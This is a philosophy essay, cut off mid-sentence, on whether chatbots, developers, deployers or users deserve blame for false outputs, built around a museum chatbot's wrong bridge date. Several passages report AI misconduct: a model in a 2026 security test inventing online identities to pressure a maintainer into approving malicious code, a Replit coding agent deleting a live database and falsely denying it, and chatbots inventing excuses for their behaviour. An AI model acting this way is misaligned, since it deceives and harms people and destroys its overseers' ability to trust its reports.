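P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) contrasts two attitudes we can take towards a person. When we take the participant attitude, we are involved with someone and care how they regard us. A man who treads on my hand while trying to help me may hurt me as much as one who does it out of contempt, but I will resent the second man much more. Gratitude and forgiveness are also responses to the goodwill people show us, or fail to show. When we take the objective attitude, we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. We may fear or pity such a person, but we don't resent him. Strawson adds that "you cannot reason with him", only pretend to.

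Strawson also distinguishes two kinds of plea that people offer for someone who has injured us. People who say "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" are asking us not to resent this particular injury, while still treating him as responsible for what he does. People who say "He's only a child" are asking us to stop seeing him as a proper target of resentment. The guide whose guidebook misled her can use the first kind of plea, while "It's only a language model" is the second kind.

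People often support that plea by saying that a chatbot just calculates probabilities. Strawson's argument suggests that this is the wrong reason. He was discussing determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything people do. If determinism is true, it applies to everyone, so it can't be why we take the objective attitude only to some people. We take it to a severely deranged man because he is unable to take part in ordinary relationships. Similarly, the fact that 1931 came out of a calculation doesn't settle whether anyone should resent the chatbot. That depends on whether the chatbot can show regard or disregard for the person it is answering.

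A guide who makes up a date to get rid of a visitor shows that she doesn't care whether she misleads him. A chatbot that guesses a date would show the same indifference only if it could care about misleading people, and giving a false date is no evidence that it can.

However, chatbots don't fit Strawson's contrast perfectly. He thinks we can't quarrel or reason with someone toward whom our attitude is wholly objective. But a visitor can show the chatbot the newspaper notice, point out that the notice is older than the guidebook, and get a sensibly revised date. This looks like reasoning, at least about dates. So we may be able to argue with a chatbot but have no grounds to resent it.

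### What could blame achieve?

Blame might still be worthwhile if it did some good. When people blame one another, they can protest against a wrong, demand an answer from the wrongdoer and change how he behaves.

Protest is the form of blame least likely to succeed with a chatbot. When the van driver blames the careless witness, he rejects the witness's disregard for him, even if the witness never changes. If the chatbot has no attitude to the woman with the plaque, she has no disregard to reject. She could complain in public, which might warn other visitors and embarrass the museum, but she would then be addressing people, as she would in a bad product review.

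Demanding an answer seems more promising, because chatbots will explain themselves at length, but they may invent the explanation. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a user who asked a chatbot for links to its sources. It said it couldn't provide any and, when asked why, replied that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, the chatbot withdrew them and said it had no insight into the reasons for the policy. Its first explanation seems to have been one more plausible guess. People invent reasons too, but we can often hold them to the reasons they give. With a chatbot, asking "How do you know?" is most useful when the answer includes a document that the visitor can open.

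Blame can sometimes change a chatbot's behaviour. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) expect it to be an important source of feedback for artificial agents that deal with people. An angry message may improve the rest of a conversation, and a developer may use it in training. But a thumbs-down button can provide the same feedback, and pressing it needn't involve blaming anything. Training is also one of the things Strawson lists under the objective attitude. He takes seriously the complaint that an effect on behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it. So we don't need blame for the purpose it serves best with a chatbot, which is to change its behaviour.

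### What is a chatbot's apology worth?

An apology is the usual response to justified blame. In Strawson's account, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that the attitude behind his action could justifiably be resented, and gives it up for the future.

Magnus and colleagues told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers "the other day" had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this was and wanted to help make things right. It also asked what the topic had been, so it had apologised for an answer it couldn't identify or check.

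To explain what is missing, Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's idea of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility, committing to reform and feeling sorrow or guilt. At the other extreme is the rote apology, such as a bank's recorded apology for a delay. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can produce only rote apologies, however elaborate the wording. A person who apologises takes a stand on her own conduct rather than just reporting a fact, and she and the person she wronged must recognise each other as moral agents.

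This argument relies partly on the disputed claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and partly on the claim that they forget earlier conversations, which Magnus and colleagues admit is not true of every version. Their best evidence is that chatbots tend to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, likewise observed that a chatbot might apologise for a correct answer if a user called it wrong. But they were writing when Microsoft's and Google's first chatbots were new, and developers could well train this tendency away.

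Magnus and colleagues allow for such progress. A better chatbot might apologise only for real mistakes, apologise more for serious ones and reliably signal that it will avoid similar errors. Its apologies would then be informative, as a good warning light is, but they still wouldn't express remorse.

Until then, apologies can do harm. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred chatbot apologies that included explanation and empathy. A moving apology might restore a visitor's trust even though the chatbot's dates are no more reliable than before. A plain correction would serve her better, such as "I had no source for 1931, and the newspaper notice gives 1934."

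### Informants and mere sources

One could object that we already treat chatbots as far more than warning lights. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues this using the distinction, drawn by Edward Craig and developed by Miranda Fricker, between a "mere source" of information and an "informant". A thermometer is a mere source. We may check whether it is accurate, but we don't wonder whether it is sincere. An informant is a speaker whose word we can trust or challenge.

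Petruzella argues that people who chat with a language model usually treat it as an informant. They push back when an answer seems wrong, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, expect the model to be consistent, and get frustrated when it is evasive. Companies encourage this by building chatbots that converse and apologise. He doesn't present these observations as formal social science, and he grants that some experts treat chatbots as mere sources.

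We also judge maps for accuracy, rely on clocks and get frustrated with printers, so these habits don't set chatbots apart from instruments. Challenges and retractions are better evidence of a difference, because we don't ask instruments such as thermometers to reconsider their readings.

It would help to know whether the chatbot retracts incorrect answers more often than correct ones. Suppose researchers reply "That's wrong" to 100 correct dates and 100 incorrect ones. If the chatbot withdraws 90 of the incorrect dates and only 10 of the correct ones, users have good reason to challenge it and to take its retractions seriously. If it withdraws 90 of each, it is just retracting whatever users object to. But even the first result wouldn't show that the chatbot had a duty to correct itself, since the thermometer with the feedback button also corrects itself after complaints and has no such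 duty.

Petruzella anticipates the reply that we only treat chatbots as if they were informants. He answers that if our exchanges with them are real testimony, we take on the commitments that come with it, but if they are an elaborate pretence, we should ask why we keep it up.

Magnus and colleagues discuss the philosopher Fintan Mallory's proposal that treating chatbot outputs as assertions is a useful kind of make-believe. A friend may help you find a star by telling you to look up from Orion's belt, and neither of you needs to think there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a visitor can treat a chatbot's output "The bridge opened in 1934" as somebody's claim because this helps him learn about the bridge. Magnus and colleagues point out that make-believe apologies have no such use, because they would only tell us something fictional about the chatbot.

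Petruzella's argument also places duties on users, not on chatbots. He is mainly interested in chatbots' statements about their own inner states. He thinks people dismiss these statements out of prejudice, and he concludes that users have a duty to evaluate them fairly. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a chatbot must state only what it knows. A habit can't create such a duty by itself either, just as a custom of scolding a dry well wouldn't give the well a duty to fill up.

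### Hallucinations, lies and bullshit

The words people use for false outputs also suggest different views about blame. Someone who calls an output a "hallucination" is evaluating the output without blaming the system, since even a person who hallucinates isn't usually at fault for it.

Anyone who calls a statement a lie accuses the speaker. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. In a classic experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, the speaker's belief mattered most and whether the statement was actually false mattered least. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a statement that happened to be true, 70% of participants still said he was lying. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends more on the speaker's mind than on the facts. The chatbot's guess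 of 1931 isn't a lie, because guessing a date doesn't involve believing it is wrong.

"Bullshit" can be used to blame a speaker or only to evaluate an output. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used it for statements that people make without caring whether they are true. Several writers have applied the term to chatbots, including Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). It is an accusation when applied to a person, who could have cared about the truth, but when applied to an output it may only mean that the process behind it was insensitive to the truth. In that sense the lucky guess of 1934 is also bullshit, so the word picks out much the same fault as the knowledge norm does.

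*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) adopts this second sense and calls it "bullshit without bullshitter". DeVilling proposes to assess outputs for "epistemic responsibility", without assuming that models have minds, by comparing how firmly an output states a claim with how much evidence the system has for it. For example, a chatbot with no access to delivery records shouldn't say flatly that a parcel will arrive within five days.

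DeVilling also shows that a model with accurate confidence may still fail this test. Suppose a model is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is accurate, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, a reader who trusts them will be wrong 15 times without warning.

This is a sensible way to grade outputs, and it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. But the words "responsibility" and "liar" make the standard sound like an accusation, even though DeVilling denies that the system is a deceiver with intentions. The paper also goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in the rewards used to train models, since developers reward some answers for being correct.

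"Dishonesty" is the hardest of these words to classify. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one, it invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

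The invented identities resemble a lie much more than the guess of 1931 does, because they could help the model only if the maintainer took them for real people. The guess didn't depend on anyone being wrong about the bridge. We could still use "dishonesty" to describe how the model tends to behave, and so what its developer needs to fix, without thinking anyone should resent the model. Accusing the model wouldn't clear the people involved either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute acknowledged that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

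### Do people blame machines?

Stuart and Kneer report that philosophers consider it patently absurd to blame robots. Many other people are willing to do it.

In Kneer's experiment, 333 people read about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was true because the manager had just gone out, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% that the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

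But the story stipulates that the robot thinks one thing and says another, so the results show only that people will call a robot a liar if they accept that it has a liar's state of mind. They might not say this of a chatbot that guessed a date.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart tested how much the machine's supposed abilities matter. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater. In the simplest version, Jarvis has no concepts of pollution or human health. In the second, it has both concepts and can form hypotheses about what people think. In the third, it also has something like emotions.

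Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no clear difference. Yet they considered it about equally wrong for all three robots to use the fertiliser. Kneer and Stuart find this curious, but it makes sense if participants thought the decision was bad whichever robot made it, and based blame on whether the robot seemed to understand the risk.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used stories based on real incidents, such as an AI system labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the first of three studies, 180 people divided responsibility, on average giving about 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. So people will assign some responsibility to an AI system, but not much when they can also assign it to the system's makers.

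### Does blaming the machine let its makers off?

More than one person can be fully to blame for the same mistake, as when a police officer fails to check a careless witness's story. Blaming a chatbot therefore needn't reduce anyone else's blame, but people may reason as though it did.

Joo's third study tested this with 101 people, who read about an AI system that showed violent videos to a small child. Half were told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility as follows.

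| Party | AI without a personality | "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 6% | 10% |
| The team managing the AI | 31% | 30% |
| The programmer | 23% | 25% |
| The company | 29% | 23% |
| The government | 11% | 11% |

The company's share of the blame fell, but the drop was barely significant on a one-tailed test for a decrease. In Joo's second study, participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name and hobbies raised its rating from 2.4 to 3.0, but the company's rating didn't fall. The apparent shift of blame may therefore come partly from asking people to divide a fixed total.

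Other evidence suggests that the worry is real. Kneer and Stuart's participants tended to blame the farming company less when its robot was more sophisticated, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the parties were people or machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a decision escaped punishment more easily if they delegated it to a machine than to another person.

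However, people sometimes blame others as well as the machine. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants read one of three stories about a deceptive robot. When the robot concealed an ability, 85% said that someone or something else was also deceiving people, and they often mentioned whoever had programmed or directed it. In the other two stories, where the robot told a lie or seemed to have an ability or feeling that it lacked, about 75% attributed the deception to the robot alone. This is worrying for chatbots because a falsehood in fluent first-person sentences looks more like the robot's lie than like a hidden ability, so people may attribute the deception to the chatbot alone.

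If a chatbot can't be at fault, any blame people shift onto it is taken away from someone who might deserve it. The woman with the plaque does no harm by telling the chatbot off, unless its apology satisfies her and she never writes to the museum.

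## When does a false output show that the developer is at fault?

Suppose the woman with the plaque writes to the museum, which forwards her letter to the company that developed the chatbot. She could accuse the company of telling her something it didn't know, as though the chatbot were only its mouthpiece, or of being careless about how often its chatbot gives false answers. Carelessness is easier to establish, because the company can be careless without having told her anything.

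### Speaking through someone else

People often make assertions through others, and philosophers call these proxy assertions. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives the example of a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. When she says "guilty", the jury is giving its finding, even if she voted the other way. The foreperson is the proxy, and the jury, on whose behalf she speaks, is the principal.

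Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, extended the idea to programs that compose their own sentences. In his analogy, a father, Bart, sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to the shop for a bag of whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the brands or the exact price, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa has to talk to the shopkeeper and adapt to what the shop has, but if anyone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart has to answer. Nickel thinks a program that writes driving directions can do a job similar to Lisa's. The program composes the message, but responsibility for it lies with a person, a company or nobody.

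Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) discuss an AI system that tells drivers what fines they owe. As Williams and Bayne describe the case, the police department that uses the system implicitly endorses the letters it writes, so a letter can count as the department's demand even if no officer has read it. On Arora's (2024) account, even a machine as simple as a talking clock makes assertions on somebody's behalf.

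If the company asserted 1931 through its chatbot, then the company, which can have duties, broke the knowledge norm. We wouldn't need to decide whether the chatbot believes anything.

### Whose message is "1931"?

Bart wanted flour, the police department wants speeding drivers to pay, and someone at the railway chose the words of the recorded "mind the gap" announcement. But nobody at the chatbot company wanted to tell anyone that the bridge opened in 1931, and probably nobody there had heard of the bridge. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot typically has no clear principal. One of Nickel's own examples raises the same difficulty, because Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one has ever considered.

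A company could endorse its chatbot's answers in advance, as the police department does. Williams and Bayne accept that this might work for a chatbot that writes on behalf of an organisation, but it doesn't cover the general chatbots that most people use. Their developers often warn users that answers may be wrong, which is closer to refusing to endorse them.

But such warnings shouldn't always succeed. Nickel describes a company whose automated system sells airline tickets at old prices because nobody has updated it with recent increases. The company might claim that these sales aren't binding, since it never intended them. If it could keep the sales that suited it and disown the others, customers couldn't rely on the system. So we have good reason to hold the company to the prices its system quotes, whatever it intended. But this reason depends on the fact that the company set up the system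 to make agreements on its behalf, whereas the chatbot's developer didn't put the chatbot on the museum's website to state the developer's own views about bridges.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem, which also affects chatbots that have a principal. Someone who reads out a prepared statement is only a conduit for another person's assertion. A press officer who answers unexpected questions has more freedom, but she makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can criticise her if she gets this wrong. The chatbot had no prepared statement about the bridge, so it wasn't just a conduit. If it was more like the press officer, we still have to ask whether it can make assertions.

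Green and Michel could reply that a proxy needs less understanding when it acts within its principal's existing commitments. A tax official can write "You owe $198" on behalf of a state without forming elaborate intentions about the taxpayer's thoughts. That seems right for taxes and speeding fines, because the law and the facts determine what the letter should contain. But nobody could have worked out 1931 from any commitment the company had about the bridge.

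### If the company asserted every answer

Suppose the company asserts whatever its chatbot outputs in answer to a factual question. If the chatbot gives a million such answers a day and 2% are false, the company makes 20,000 false assertions daily and breaks the knowledge norm with each one, however careful it has been.

Many of the true answers would break the norm too. Nobody at the company knows when the bridge opened, so even the true answer, 1934, would be asserted without knowledge. We could reply that companies can know things none of their employees know, as a bank arguably knows a customer's balance when no employee has looked at it. That might cover a date the chatbot found in an archive, but it wouldn't cover a lucky guess. The company would also contradict itself whenever its chatbot told one visitor 1931 and the next 1934.

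A defender of the proxy view could say that a careful company has an excuse for most of these breaches. To decide whether it does, we would have to look at how it trained and tested the chatbot and what it told people about the results. We can do that without first supposing that the company made 20,000 false assertions.

### From a standard to a duty

The case against a careless developer has four steps:

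1. A chatbot's answers to factual questions ought to meet a standard, such as being true because they came from a reliable source.
2. Some party can foresee roughly how often the answers will fail to meet it, and can influence how often this happens.
3. That party ought to take reasonable steps to make the failures rarer and less harmful.
4. If it doesn't take them, and has no excuse, it is to blame.

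The "ought" in step 1 expresses a standard, so it doesn't give the chatbot a duty. *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel 2023) uses norms in this way. It proposes that developers design chatbots to satisfy norms of good conversation, and it takes no position on whether such systems could have minds. If a chatbot answers a question about London's weather with "It's raining", we can check whether that is true without asking what the chatbot believes.

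Step 2 is about error rates. The company could have predicted that a model trained to answer nearly everything would often be wrong about events that only one newspaper recorded, even though it couldn't have predicted that its chatbot would give 1931 as the year this bridge opened. Similarly, a drug company can find out how many patients a medicine will make ill without being able to say which ones.

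We have seen that a clock whose owner is dead can be defective without anyone having a duty to mend it, so Sellars was wrong to think that every standard of this sort implies a duty for somebody. Being able to foresee and influence the failures isn't enough to create one either, since an engineer at a rival company might know how to improve the chatbot but has no duty to do so. Step 3 therefore needs a moral principle, for example that people who invite others to rely on something ought to take reasonable care that it deserves their reliance. The developer invites reliance when it offers a model for answering questions, and so does the museum when it puts the chatbot on its website. A hobbyist who builds a chatbot for his own amusement invites nobody to rely on it, so he would owe no such care to a burglar who consulted it.

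None of this requires the chatbot to assert anything or to have duties. It also doesn't require the developer to have known anything about the bridge.

### How much does one false answer reveal?

Suppose a careful company's chatbot gives false answers 2% of the time and a careless company's does so 10% of the time. If a randomly chosen answer is false, it is five times as likely to have come from the careless company, so a false answer seems to be good evidence of carelessness.

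But the woman wrote in because the answer she got was false, so it isn't a random sample of the chatbot's answers. If each chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year, the careful company's chatbot gives 200 false ones and the careless company's gives 1,000, so both companies will probably receive letters like hers. A letter about one wrong date is therefore weak evidence of which company she is dealing with. Checking 100 answers chosen at random would be more informative, since about 2 should be false for the careful company and about 10 for the careless one.

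A pattern of errors can also be evidence that the developer is at fault. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to send drivers past its shops instead of by the fastest route. A driver who ends up on a slow road can't tell from one journey whether the map was out of date or somebody was cheating. If the slow routes nearly always pass the same company's coffee shops, cheating is the better explanation.

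Chatbot errors can form patterns too. A chatbot's confident tone and omissions usually result from its design and from limits set during training, according to *Would AI Lie to You?* in Communications of the ACM. If a chatbot states guesses about small bridges as firmly as it names capital cities, its developer may have rewarded it for guessing. Such a pattern is a reason to examine the developer's choices, but it doesn't prove negligence, because the developer may have tried to prevent the guessing and only partly succeeded.

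### What does a developer owe?

A developer ought to test its model before offering it to the public, using the kinds of question that people will actually ask. A model with a good average score can still have a very high error rate on obscure dates. The developer should also keep checking after release, because people find uses for chatbots that nobody tested.

The developer also ought not to train and choose its models by scores that reward guessing. Penalizing wrong answers is one way to avoid this, though a developer may find a better one. The developer should also let the model abstain. It would undo much of the benefit if it trained a model to say when it doesn't know and then sold it with a standing instruction to "always give a definite answer", or with a form that accepts only a four-digit year. But a model that declines half the questions it could have answered isn't much use, so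 the developer's duty is to strike a sensible balance.

Finally, the developer ought to be honest about the errors that remain. Users see the wording of an answer but not the probabilities behind it, so an unqualified "1931" suggests more certainty than those probabilities justify. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every chatbot, so it doesn't help users decide whether to trust this one about bridges. A warning that it is "often wrong about local events before 1950" would be more useful, if it appears where visitors will read it and not only in a long technical report.

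The duty doesn't require every sentence to be true. The old newspaper notice might itself contain a misprint, and a chatbot that reported it correctly would then give a false date. A chatbot could be guaranteed never to state a falsehood only if it answered nothing. If a model's errors are dangerous for some purpose and the company can't make them rare enough, it shouldn't offer the model for that purpose. But one foreseeable error can't always be enough to forbid release, because by that standard nobody could publish a guidebook.

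### Three developers with the same error rate

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each sell a chatbot to museums. Each chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year, and 2% of them are wrong.

Alder tested its model on several thousand questions about local history. It found that most errors concerned events with very few sources, and trained the model to decline more of those questions. Some errors remained, so it told museums about them and advised visitors to check a date before relying on it for anything important. Birch never tested its model. Cedar ran the same tests as Alder and knew about the same weakness, but advertised its chatbot as "reliable enough to use without checking".

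Each chatbot gives 200 false answers a year, and these answers are equally bad by a standard that applies to answers. A visitor who gets 1931 from Alder's chatbot is just as misinformed as one who gets it from Cedar's. But Alder seems blameless if a 2% error rate is tolerable for this purpose and it didn't ignore an easy way to do better. Birch is to blame for not finding out how often its model was wrong. Cedar is more to blame because it knew about the problem and discouraged people from protecting themselves against it.

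Cedar has also broken the knowledge norm in the ordinary way, because the advertisement is the company's own assertion and the people who wrote and approved it knew it was false. If Birch had advertised its chatbot as "98% accurate", it would have asserted something true that it didn't know, like the guide who guesses 1934. So a developer can have a duty to follow the norm when it describes its model, even if the model has no such duty.

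Birch didn't test its chatbot and would have sold it just as readily if the error rate had been 20%. It exposed museums to that risk without telling them. Birch might object that its failure to test hurt nobody because its chatbot is no worse than Alder's, but a driver who crosses a junction with his eyes shut could make a similar excuse if he hit nothing.

Whether Birch is also to blame for the *plaque* depends on whether testing would have prevented the mistake. If Birch had tested the model, it would probably have discovered the weakness and could have warned the museum, and the woman might then have checked the date. If she would have checked, Birch's carelessness helped cause the mistake. But if she would have ignored any warning, testing might have changed nothing. Birch would still be to blame for taking the risk, but not clearly for what was engraved.

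Whether Alder has acted well also depends on what its chatbot is used for. If the chatbot answered questions about doses of medicine, 200 wrong answers a year could kill people. A warning wouldn't be enough, and Alder ought not to sell the chatbot for that purpose until such errors were much rarer.

### Negligent falsehoods

Outsiders usually can't see what a company did before it released a model, but they could apply the standard proposed in *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) to the model's answers. The standard requires AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

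A ban on negligent falsehoods is broader than a ban on lying, and it is easier to apply because nobody has to find out what a system believes or intends. The chatbot's guess of 1931 would probably count as a negligent falsehood if other current systems could tell that they had no grounds for a date. If the chatbot had copied 1931 from a normally excellent guidebook, its answer would still be false but probably not negligent. The lucky guess of 1934 can't be a negligent falsehood because it is true, but it still violates a knowledge standard, which is stricter in this case.

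The proposal uses the word "negligent" to grade what a system states, even though the word seems to accuse someone. A negligent falsehood may still be evidence that the developer was negligent, because it shows that the model did worse than other systems of its time could have done. One current model reportedly gives false answers to only about 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, while others do so for more than half. The developers of those other models can't easily claim that nobody knows how to make a model decline to answer. They might have had a good reason to accept more errors, but they should be able to explain it.

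*Truthful AI* suggests that institutions should evaluate systems before and after release, and that the standards should rise over time. It may be reasonable to hold machines to a higher standard than people, because machines' statements are easier to check at scale and few people would mind if machines were not allowed to lie.

In practice, though, an institution can only enforce its own judgement of what is true. If its assessors relied on the misprinted guidebook, they would mark 1934 as false and 1931 as true. Developers would then do best by training their models to match the assessors' judgements, which are usually but not always right. The institution would therefore need a way for people to challenge its verdicts, for example by producing the newspaper notice. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes something similar for the outputs themselves, which would have to rest on warrants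 that people can challenge and not on confidence alone.

### Are there gaps in responsibility?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes at length one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias concludes that we can't justly hold the manufacturer responsible.

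Löhr reports that Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, and also Daniel Tigard, reply that cases like this may be accidents. When a tree falls on a well-kept road during a storm, we don't think someone must be to blame. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces ethical failures in AI to human design choices and arrangements for accountability, even when it is hard to see how a system works.

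The manufacturer also had more control than it appears to have in the example. Although it couldn't foresee that the executive would be stranded that day, it could foresee that a lift which learns to reduce *average* waiting times might sometimes make one person wait a very long time. It could have added a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning, but treats this as a separate point, when it is the main one for a developer whose chatbot gives false answers.

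Löhr thinks chatbots create a different gap, which these replies don't close. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. You tell it to turn the oven on at six, it says it will, and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that Alexa is still learning. Löhr argues that Amazon is responsible for its product but not for many of the particular things it tells you. Yet a promise or a statement normally commits somebody to the person who hears it. So we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or admit we have no words for what they do.

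Löhr seems right that Amazon doesn't answer for each sentence as its speaker. But we can still describe what happened by saying that Alexa produced the words "Ok, sure!" and the oven stayed off, just as a ticket machine can display "Printing your ticket" and then print nothing. If Amazon sells an assistant that will make many mistakes in its first year, it ought to tell buyers which tasks not to trust it with yet. "It is still learning" is a poor excuse when the company chose to let it learn while customers dealt with its mistakes. The excuse is even weaker for most current chatbots, because their parameters normally stay fixed after release.

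Companies sometimes accept this kind of responsibility. Communications of the ACM reports that a coding agent from Replit erased a live database during a test project and then produced a false denial. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised new safety measures. Neither he nor the company had issued the false denial, but his apology made sense because they were responsible for the agent they had built and released.

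Sometimes an answer is false even though everyone took reasonable care. Then nobody is to blame, though somebody may still owe the visitor a correction. The absence of anyone to blame is a gap in responsibility only if every bad answer must be someone's fault.

The opposite mistake is to insist on blaming someone. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn in *The Testimony Gap* that we may hold people responsible for outputs they had no means of checking. Suppose the museum names its archivist as the person responsible for all 10,000 of the chatbot's answers. If each takes ten minutes to check, she will need about 1,667 hours, or most of a working year. If she has other duties, it would be unfair to blame her for missing 1931, and the museum's managers would be at fault for pretending that she had checked it.

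### The museum and the person who passes it on

Garcia-Godinez proposes a framework for dividing responsibility between human principals and their proxies. If an estate agent misdescribes a flat, the landlord may have misinformed her, or she may have invented the details. A non-agent chatbot can't share the blame, so we have to divide the blame among the people and organisations around it.

The museum is the deployer, the body that offers the chatbot to the public. It knows better than the developer what visitors will ask, and it has the archive. It could test the chatbot on a hundred local questions whose answers its archivist knows, connect it to the archive and tell visitors what the chatbot does badly. The museum's duty also grows with what it learns. Once the woman's letter arrives, the museum knows the chatbot gives a false date for the bridge. If it does nothing and the chatbot tells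 another visitor 1931 a month later, he has a stronger complaint than she had.

The developer and the museum also depend on each other. The museum can't consider test results that the developer has hidden, and a developer's careful warning is useless if the museum removes it. The table shows how blame for the plaque might shift with the facts.

| What happened | Who seems most at fault |
|---|---|
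| The developer knew that the model was bad at obscure dates and hid this from the museum | The developer |
| The developer warned the museum, which removed the warning from its website | The museum |
| The website told visitors to check dates before relying on them, and the woman didn't | The woman |
| The developer never tested the model, and the museum put it online without trying it | The developer and the museum |
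| Everyone took reasonable care, but the archive's own record was wrong | Nobody |

If a museum puts an untested chatbot online, the developer's carelessness does not make the museum any less careless. Courts can make a company pay for a mistake without blaming the company, so how they divide the cost does not necessarily show who was at fault.

The woman relied on the chatbot, but she also passed its answer on. She chose the words on the plaque, so she is asserting to everyone who walks past that the bridge opened in 1931. The knowledge norm applies to her as to any other speaker, and she didn't know the date. An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that people shouldn't share a model's text as if someone had written it. When someone makes a claim in public, others keep track of whether it was right, and the speaker would be cheating to say afterwards that it was only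 machine output.

Sparrow and Flenady similarly hold that a machine's output can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it. If others dispute the claim, the person who vouched for it can't pass her responsibility to the machine by saying "the machine said so". That answer at most excuses her and doesn't show that the claim was justified. Sparrow and Flenady don't expect her to understand the machine completely, since it may be enough that a person of sound judgement has watched it work reliably over time.

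We excused the guide who took 1931 from a normally excellent guidebook, and the woman should also be excused if the museum invited her to ask the chatbot about local history and gave her no reason to doubt the answer. Her excuse is weaker if she saw a warning or knew that the chatbot had been wrong before. The engraving also matters, because a mistake in metal is harder to correct than one in conversation. If she had only told a neighbour, "The museum's chatbot gives 1931, but I haven't checked," she would have asserted only what she knew.

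## How does the law separate a defective product from a careless maker?

If the woman wants somebody to pay for a new plaque, a lawyer would probably consider two kinds of claim. One is that the chatbot was a defective product. The other is that the developer or the museum was negligent, meaning that it failed to take the reasonable care it owed her.

If a new kettle bursts and scalds its owner, a court deciding a product liability claim asks whether the kettle was as safe as people are entitled to expect. How carefully the manufacturer ran its factory makes no difference, which is why lawyers call this strict liability, or liability without fault. In a negligence claim, the court looks at what the manufacturer did, such as how it tested its kettles, so the claim can fail even if the kettle was defective.

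Strict liability therefore starts from something like a standard, while negligence starts from a duty. But strict liability also makes somebody pay, which a standard alone does not. The law needs a further rule, addressed to the manufacturer, to get from "this kettle is unsafe" to "you owe her £2,000". A manufacturer can owe the money under that rule without being to blame. European legislators defend this as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology.

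Negligence doesn't match blame exactly either. In the English case of *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the man teaching her. She was doing her best, and most of us would excuse her, but the court found her negligent because it judged her by the standard of a competent driver.

### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet used it to decide a case about a chatbot. The directive treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name on the product also counts as one. A museum that offered the chatbot under its own brand might therefore be liable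 as if it had built it.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A toaster that doesn't toast is a bad toaster, but it is legally defective only if it is unsafe. Smoke alarms are different because their purpose is to prevent damage, so a court should take into account that an alarm failed to go off.

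Several of the directive's other rules matter for chatbots:

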